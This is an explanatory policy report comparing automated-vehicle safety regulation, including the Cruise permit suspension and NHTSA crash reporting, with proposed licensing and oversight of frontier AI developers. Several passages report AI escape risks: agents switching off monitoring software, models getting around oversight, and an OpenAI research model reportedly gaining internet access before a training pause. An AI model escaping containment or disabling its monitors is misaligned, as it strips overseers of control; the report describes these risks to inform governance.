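# Automated-Driving Safety Levers and Their Counterparts for Frontier AI Developers

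## Who governs automated vehicles and who governs frontier AI developers

Automated vehicles are cars and trucks in which software does some or all of the driving. Companies have run them on public roads for more than a decade, and in that time governments, courts, insurers and investors have gained several *levers*, or ways for outsiders to influence how a company handles safety. These levers are permits, compulsory crash reports, recalls, lawsuits, insurance requirements, funding decisions and technical standards. Frontier developers, the lawmakers' term for companies that build the most capable AI models, face fewer and newer levers. Some resemble the ones in driving, and others exist only as proposals.

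### Automated driving and its American regulators

"Self-driving" can refer to two kinds of product that American law treats differently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety agency, distinguishes them using a five-level engineering scale, restated in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system can control both at once. Both count as driver assistance because the human must stay continuously engaged in driving; Tesla's Autopilot is an example. From Level 3 upward, the product is an *automated driving system* (ADS), hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3, a human must still be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready, provided the vehicle stays on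 the streets and within the speeds and weather it was designed for. Level 5 has no such limits. The robotaxis of Waymo, which Alphabet owns, are Level 4. An ADS is still an ADS when a safety operator sits behind the wheel, and a prototype counts as one if its developer intends it to become one.

Much of the public argument about autonomous vehicles fails to separate them from cars with driver assistance, which a human is supposed to supervise. The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), for example, opens its case for regulation with nearly 400 crashes, six of them fatal, that involved cars with driver assistance between July 2021 and May 2022.

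NHTSA's authority covers the vehicle. The agency writes safety standards, gathers information on crashes and defects, and enforces recall duties. An ADS is "motor vehicle equipment" under the federal Safety Act, so a fault in a robotaxi's software falls under the same defect law as a fault in its brakes. But manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal standards, without NHTSA examining them first, and those standards contain almost nothing on how software should drive. In a proposal described by The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Amin Yacoub wants Congress to give NHTSA authority over the technology itself.

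The agency has started work on something more modest under its existing powers. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. According to the Office of Management and Budget's rulemaking site, NHTSA would first ask the public how to assess an ADS, and expects eventually to identify driving skills that it can check with objective, repeatable tests.

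States govern driving by registering vehicles, licensing drivers, writing traffic law, setting insurance requirements and deciding through their courts who pays after a crash. Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026) reported that the insurers' trade association NAMIC listed much the same powers as ones states should keep. The division between state and federal authority was clear while every driver was a person. When software drives, a state deciding who may drive is in effect judging a company's product, and federal rules on vehicle behaviour also regulate driving.

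California divides its share of the authority between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy automated vehicles on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission, which oversees passenger carriers, decides whether a company may carry the public and charge fares, so a robotaxi business needs approval from both. Texas, long the more permissive state, now also requires permits for fully autonomous vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped* (2025).

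Congress could change this division of authority. A pending bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would override state and local bans on deploying automated passenger vehicles, though in the summer of 2026 the Eno Center for Transportation judged such a law unlikely in the current session (*Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*). *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Souweidane, 2026), from Congress's research service, lists options that include expanding federal research and driver education, keeping the status quo, and reducing the federal role.

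The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and publishes recommendations. It cannot write rules, fine companies or order recalls, so its influence depends on whether NHTSA, the states or the companies act on its findings.

In Europe, the main check comes before sale, when a manufacturer must get a government authority's approval of a vehicle's design, including its automated driving system. One member state's approval generally opens the whole EU market. In the United States, a manufacturer can sell a vehicle without this approval, but may be investigated afterward. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that AI regulation varies so much around the world that it is an extra hurdle for products meant for several markets.

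### Frontier developers and internal use

The term "frontier AI" entered policy debate with a definition based on danger. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used it for highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose "could" because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a rule that required proof of them would start too late. They acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to apply, and suggested the amount of training computation as an initial proxy.

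California took that route in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning. A company can therefore qualify before it has a product. Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed kinds of conduct, such as help with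 a weapon of mass destruction or a model's escape from its developer's control.

*Internal use* is a developer's use or testing of a model that it has not released to the public. A model can do harm at this stage. Developers' staff run unreleased models as agents, giving them a goal, passwords and the ability to execute code on machines that may connect to the internet. Such an agent could break into another organisation's systems or switch off the software that monitors it. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the whole product.

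Some of the danger from frontier AI arises before release, which is the step outsiders can see. Driving has no close parallel, because a prototype car on a closed track endangers few people besides the staff, and strangers are at risk only once it reaches a public road. NHTSA's reporting order and California's driving permits both apply from that point, to prototypes and finished vehicles alike.

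SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

That office, the state's disaster agency, receives the confidential summaries and reviews the incident reports that frontier developers must file. From January 2027, it must also publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents. The act gives it no power to stop a model. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill called its approach "very light-touch", much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

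The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine its provider. The Office supervises general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), an expert study that Newsom commissioned, warns that such thresholds are imperfect proxies that governments will need to keep updating.

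The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce and the UK government's AI Security Institute test frontier models, sometimes before release, by agreement with the developers. Neither can compel access or block a launch. Like the NTSB, they have expertise but no regulatory power, although the NTSB has a legal right to examine the wreckage from a crash.

### Recalls, safety cases and four questions

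The same four questions apply to every lever: what triggers it, who holds it, what evidence it demands, and what follows a failure.

A *recall* is a maker's legal duty to remedy a safety defect in products already in use. A maker that finds a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety must notify owners and repair it for free, which for an ADS often means a software update. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the maker declines. The evidence consists of engineering analysis, complaints and crash records, and NHTSA carries the burden of proof if the company challenges the order in court.

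California's internal-use summaries, by contrast, are due on a schedule and go to a disaster agency. The evidence is the developer's own summary about itself. The act prescribes no next step if a summary describes something alarming, but it does prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties for violations.

Several levers can require a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a robotaxi, the top claim might be that the vehicle is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver in one city, by day and night, except in heavy rain. Narrower claims support it, such as that the vehicle detects cyclists and stops safely when a sensor fails, and each rests on simulations, track tests or road data. A critic can challenge any step in the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*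 (2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, where it was formally introduced in 1965. From there it spread to machine-learning systems in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases in driving, and in 2025 California was revising its vehicle rules to require them.

AI researchers have borrowed the safety case partly from driving. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) cites Waymo's account of how it builds them. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a validated model changes its weights and so makes the earlier validation obsolete. Companies in both driving and frontier AI therefore have to redo the safety case whenever they retrain a model.

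### Who has drawn the comparison

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser in late 2021, made the comparison as a warning in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Her premise is that self-driving software and large language models both make statistical guesses from training data without understanding their situation.

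She draws five lessons. First, automation replaces human error in driving with human error in coding, which stays hidden until something triggers it. Second, failures are hard to foresee. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints of "phantom braking", hard braking for no obvious reason, in two Tesla models. Third, guessing is a poor substitute for judgement. A robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, stopped in the middle of a left turn because it had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. Fourth, models need maintenance. Another Cruise car hit an articulated bus after its software inferred the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct laser readings. Fifth, failures spread through the surrounding system. When 20 Cruise cars lost their connection, they boxed in a motorist.

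Cummings concludes that agencies should define operating boundaries for systems that use AI, issue permits based on those boundaries and stop deferring to industry. She opposes a ban or a pause, and thinks governments lack the technically competent staff to do the job well. Her remark that a language model may produce nonsense while a car can kill fitted the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits agents that operate other people's computers. That change strengthens her case for oversight, but her remedy is harder to apply to general-purpose models. A robotaxi can be restricted to a mapped area and certain weather, but a general-purpose model has no comparable boundary, since the same model drafts letters, finds software flaws and answers questions about viruses.

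Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw the opposite lesson from the same history in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026). More than 278,000 people died in American traffic between 2018 and 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills to create a national framework for automated vehicles. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths, but argue that earlier and wider deployment would have saved many lives. For AI, they want Congress to bar states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

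They are right that delay does harm and that safety campaigners seldom count it. But they don't estimate how many vehicles the 2017 bills would have put on the road, or how safe those vehicles would have been. The good safety record they rely on comes from today's vehicles, which have been through years of staged testing, much of it under state permits. Their rule that real-world results should govern policy also suits driving better than catastrophic AI risk, because crashes are frequent enough to measure and each one does limited harm.

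The California Report draws a narrower comparison with driving. Bommasani and colleagues cite the reporting of vehicle defects to NHTSA, along with reporting systems for aircraft, vaccines and cyberattacks, as precedents for reporting harm from AI. They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria elsewhere have made useful reports hard to find. This comparison has already affected the law, since the Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations.

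Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a more hopeful lesson in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare four companies and find that the safer ones were more successful commercially. Waymo was cautious and now leads. Cruise was more aggressive and shut down, Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They believe that the link is causal and that regulation helped because it was light and spread across several agencies, and because companies could always lose their licence. Four companies are a small sample for a causal claim, and the outcome for one is still undecided. The mechanism is still plausible, and in Cruise's case it depended on a permit that a regulator could revoke. Frontier developers need no comparable permit to train or release a model in the United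 States.

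## Driving permits, the suspension of Cruise and proposals to license frontier models

A *permit* is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and whoever issues it can suspend it. In driving, suspending a permit works faster than the other levers because the agency can stop the cars first and settle any dispute afterwards, as California did with Cruise in 2023. Several bills proposed in Congress in 2026 would let the government block a frontier model.

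### California's staged permits

California's DMV issues permits in three stages. The first allows testing with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who can take over. The second allows testing with nobody at the wheel, and the third allows deployment, meaning the public can use the vehicles. At each stage, the permit requirement applies when the vehicles use a public road.

The permits also set limits. In June 2022 the Public Utilities Commission first let Cruise charge for driverless rides, but only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by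 day and 150 by night.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. The car started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

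Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them video from the car. According to the DMV's suspension order, the footage officials saw ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole recording but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. But the firm's findings supported the DMV on the more important point. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, and those in the meeting chose to rely on the video instead of describing what had happened.

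On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date. The DMV said that the vehicles were not safe for public operation, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, that its conduct made testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and that public safety required an immediate stop. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. It could ask for a hearing, but only after the suspension had taken its driverless cars off the road.

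It is hard to say how much the DMV was punishing Cruise for the crash and how much for its silence. The DMV suspended Cruise 11 days after receiving the full footage, not when it learned of the collision. The footage showed both a dangerous manoeuvre and a gap in what Cruise had said. Either might have been enough, since misrepresentation is by itself a ground for suspension under the DMV's rules. Permit holders therefore have a strong reason to be candid, because they can lose the right to operate for hiding a failure even when they would not have lost it for the failure alone.

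In June 2024, the Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 settlement with Cruise, up from the $75,000 Cruise first offered, for withholding the dragging from the commission for about 15 days. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the settlement did. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars in every other state, although no regulator there had ordered it to. It never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. NHTSA separately fined Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

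### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. California had previously barred heavy autonomous vehicles from its roads. A robotaxi company therefore needs 100,000 test miles before it can deploy, half with a safety driver and half without. A truck company needs a million, of which 200,000 must be in California, according to the law firm Covington.

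These distances are too short to prove much about serious crashes. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A company with 50,000 crash-free miles can say with 95% confidence only that its cars crash less than once every 17,000 miles or so. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so that record would be compatible with a crash rate 30 times theirs. When Cruise recalled its software, it estimated that a crash like the one on 2 October might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The mileage requirement would almost certainly have missed that fault, though it can screen out a bad system.

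The rules rely on the safety case for the rest. To get a permit, a company must submit one with evidence on at least 14 topics listed by the DMV. The DMV will judge its substance, with outside technical help if it wants. Covington contrasts this with the voluntary safety self-assessments that NHTSA has invited for nearly a decade. NHTSA doesn't comment on them, and manufacturers have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products. Companies objected that California's requirement went beyond the industry's own definition of a safety case, but the DMV rejected the objection.

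Before the DMV can grant a deployment permit, the company's testing must satisfy it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules don't define that phrase, which leaves a lot to officials' judgement and puts the burden of persuasion on the company. If the company later makes any of seven kinds of change, such as a new level of automation or new days of operation, it needs a modified permit, which brings further mileage and safety-case requirements.

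Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when an automated vehicle appears to break a traffic law. Officers in San Bruno had no such option in September 2025, when they stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and there was no driver to ticket. Companies have 72 hours to respond to a notice. The DMV can also now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, which gives it formal options between a request, like the one it made to Cruise in August 2023, and a suspension. Emergency officials can order vehicles out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes.

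The rules may not last in this form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters have promised to sue and that leading state and federal policymakers want to overturn them.

### Early proposals to license AI developers

The United States has no comparable permit system for frontier models. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but a developer that files the required documents can train any model it chooses. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI needed a county permit for the gas turbines that power its data centre, but it did not need one to train models there.

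In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above some level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That summer, Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing as one way to enforce safety standards for frontier models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Congress did not enact any of these proposals.

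California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was milder than a licence because no official would have had to approve a model in advance. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in the means to shut the model down completely, and from 2026 to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, cut back the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, a change that Anthropic had asked for. Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

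### The federal bills of 2026

Within about six months, proposals in Congress went from requiring paperwork to granting powers to block models. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. This is close to a national version of SB 53. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the minimum set by state laws into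 a maximum.

The frontier provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, summarised it as a proposal for audits and transparency reports. Trahan has since revised it to go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revised text with two proposals that appeared in the same week of December, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

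A different group of senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had earlier begun negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would also let the government block a release and let the company challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

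Anthropic circulated its own bill confidentially until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording of that provision.

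| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | The developer sets its own risk thresholds; government penalises violations | The developer's published framework | Discussion draft; frontier provisions moved to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New Commerce regulator, with power to block | Tests by independent verification organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Trahan; Obernolte not formally a sponsor |
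| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator, which must approve each advanced model before release | Tests by independent verification organisations | Introduced by Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary, with power to block | Tests by government evaluators inside the company, against government standards | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Government, subject to challenge in federal court | Unsettled | No published text; talks stalled in September |
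| Anthropic's bill | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk; evaluators need no licence | Circulated privately; partial rewrite promised |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a licence in the strict sense, because it would make it illegal to release an advanced model without approval. The other blocking powers work more like the DMV's power to suspend, but they don't require a permit beforehand. If officials don't act because they are slow or lack evidence, the model would stay off the market under the MONITOR Act, but the developer could release it under the other bills.

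Anthropic's bill is furthest from the California model. The DMV suspended Cruise on its own authority after one pedestrian was injured and Cruise gave a misleading account of what had happened to her. An agency under Anthropic's bill would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would often need information that only the developer has. Such a high bar is defensible, because an official who could halt a trillion-dollar company on suspicion could also abuse that power. But courts are slow, and a model might do harm before the judge rules on whether a catastrophe is imminent.

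Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. President Trump has opposed federal legislation on AI safety, and a bill would need either his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

### What the White House asks of developers

The Trump administration has preferred agreements to laws. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to devise classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The three agencies also set the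 score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* that the order expressly does not authorize a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

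It is unclear whether a company could comfortably refuse to submit its models. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House publicly urged Meta in June to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. A month later, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary as an open question. Hashim and colleagues go further and describe the MONITOR Act's licence as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, developers face something like a permit without the protections of one. The DMV publishes its rules and must give grounds for a suspension. The White House's threshold is classified, and according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was finished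 in August but had still not been released in September.

At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) accepted a second agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

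In December the companies added dates. By the end of the month each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that missed every date would keep its legal right to operate, though it would lose some goodwill in Washington.

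### Whether China licenses its models

China comes closer to a licence. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from providers of public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and its provincial offices examine the application and test the model, and a company has to wait for them to accept its filing before it launches a public chatbot. Chinese law still distinguishes a filing from a licence, and in principle a filing only notifies the state. The regulators had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

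So the filing works as a licence to launch, but it is a narrow safety permit. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that undermines state power or the socialist system, and requires companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover internal use. Still, they show that a government can make developers submit hundreds of language models for testing before launch without stopping the industry from growing.

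### OpenAI's pause

The closest American equivalent to a suspension was a pause that a company imposed on itself. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI (November 2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, that its strongest models keep testing the containment, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company had already paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August.

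The pause went further in one respect than anything the DMV can do, because it stopped work on models that the public had never used. OpenAI also acted without waiting for an injury. But the executives who had let the problem arise also decided when the company had solved it, whereas Cruise had to satisfy an agency from which it had withheld the worst part of the incident. OpenAI also kept its existing products on sale during the pause, while Cruise lost its fares from the first day of its suspension.

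OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The sequence resembles California's three stages, with safety cases as part of the evidence, except that the company issues its own permits. This did not oblige its competitors to do the same. A company that pauses alone falls behind the others, which makes the next pause harder to justify. A regulator could reduce that pressure by applying the same conditions to every company.

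### Roads, data centres and copied weights

Releasing a model is the closest equivalent to putting a car on a public road, but a licence that applied only from release would not cover the dangers of internal use. OpenAI's model got onto the internet during research, before a licence like the MONITOR Act's would have applied. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal deployment. It would let the government cap how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

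A general-purpose model also lacks the stated operating area that a driving permit relies on. A regulator could still set some limits, such as barring internet access during training or blocking unverified customers from using the model's hacking skills. But these limits restrict who uses the model and what it connects to, and do little to narrow the tasks it is given. Evidence gathered under one set of conditions is therefore a weaker guide to how the model will behave under another.

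Suspending a model after release works only while its developer has sole control of the weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer, much as Cruise could recall its cars to the depot. Once the developer posts the weights for download, or a thief copies them, others can run and copy the model, and no order can bring the weights back.

Regulators would also find it harder to learn of a failure at a frontier AI developer. Firefighters, police and bystanders were at the scene in San Francisco, and the DMV heard about the dragging from another agency despite Cruise's silence. A failure inside a data centre may be known only to employees and recorded only in the company's own logs. A permit for frontier models would therefore need inspectors or protected whistleblowers to have the effect that the driving permit had on Cruise.

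### Two objections to licensing

Frazier and Thierer argue in their R Street Institute essay that delaying a safer technology leads to avoidable deaths. Their argument applies to permits as well as to the failed federal bills. California, for example, barred heavy automated trucks from its roads until April 2026, while in Texas the self-driving truck company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025 with nobody at the wheel. If driverless trucks prove safer than human drivers, California's ban delayed a safety benefit.

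The evidence is weaker for robotaxis. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, under Arizona's lighter rules, and paid driverless rides reached San Francisco in 2022. That gap may partly reflect permits and partly the fact that San Francisco is a much harder place to drive. California then became one of the industry's largest markets, with the strictest permits in the country. The harm from delay also depends on its length. The trucks waited for years, but the wait requested under the White House framework is at most 30 days, with early access for the defenders of critical infrastructure, who would lose most from waiting.

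Steven Koonin, a physicist and former energy official, doubts that licensing could work even if the delay were harmless. In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), he argues that tests before release are unlikely to be effective because the risks are so numerous, people use models so flexibly and the technology changes so fast. He also raises three structural objections. Inspectors can't verify who is training what, because a training run looks like any other computing job and weights can be sent across a border in seconds. Countries will abandon limits that put them at a strategic disadvantage. And AI has such broad benefits, in medicine, farming and many other fields, that no government could restrain it for long. Banks submit to supervision because they need a charter and access to the central bank, but an AI company could move abroad or publish its weights.

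Verification is easier at the frontier than Koonin suggests. His example of an undetectable project is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented computers. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of California's threshold of 10^26. Reaching that threshold would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips more than nine months at typical efficiency. A project of that scale is much harder to hide than a rented server, though better algorithms will keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs.

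Leaving the country would also be expensive for the leading American developers, because they depend on American customers and data centres. A permit could cover sales in the United States wherever the company has its headquarters, but it would not stop a developer that was willing to give up the American market or one that gave its weights away.

Koonin is right that weights are easy to copy, but this is a reason for regulators to decide before release. The DMV could let Cruise operate and suspend it later, because a suspension could still take the cars off the road. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator cannot recall the copies.

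His point about rivals is harder to answer. A car has to be on California's roads to hurt people there, but a model trained in China can hurt them from abroad. If an American permit slowed American developers by a year, the country might face foreign models more capable than its own. A review of a few weeks would do much less damage, and a permit that required developers to protect their weights from theft would help preserve their lead.

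Koonin would require developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body access to them. He also sees merit in supervision like that of bank examiners, including the power to require mitigations before a problem becomes a public crisis. An examiner with that power could order a developer to keep a model off the internet until it had fixed the model's containment. The DMV did most of this to Cruise, but no American agency could have done it to OpenAI in September 2026.

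## The federal order to report automated-vehicle crashes

A regulator can act on a failure only after learning of it. In 2023, California's DMV had to learn from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA has had a more dependable source since 2021, when it began ordering companies to report their own crashes. The order doesn't itself keep any car off the road, so its value depends on how NHTSA uses the reports. In 2026, one company's reports led to a recall.

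### Who must report, and when

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 under a clause of the federal Safety Act that lets the agency require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". Because it is an order and not a regulation, NHTSA did not have to go through the long public rulemaking process. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy, so car owners have no duty to report. It currently covers 106 companies, including carmakers such as Ford and Honda, robotaxi operators, and suppliers such as Nvidia.

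A company must report certain crashes on public roads if its automated driving system, or its Level 2 driver assistance, was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. Without this window, a crash would not have to be reported if the system gave up control just before impact. At 65 miles per hour a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the rule also includes some crashes in which the human had plenty of time to take over. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, justifies the window on the grounds that handovers take time and drivers may be confused about whether they or the software are in control.

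The order defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car need not touch anything, provided its steering or braking allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. Nobody has to decide who was at fault before reporting. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
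|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Five days | No report |
| Other property damage, if it exceeds $1,000, the automated car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less when another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

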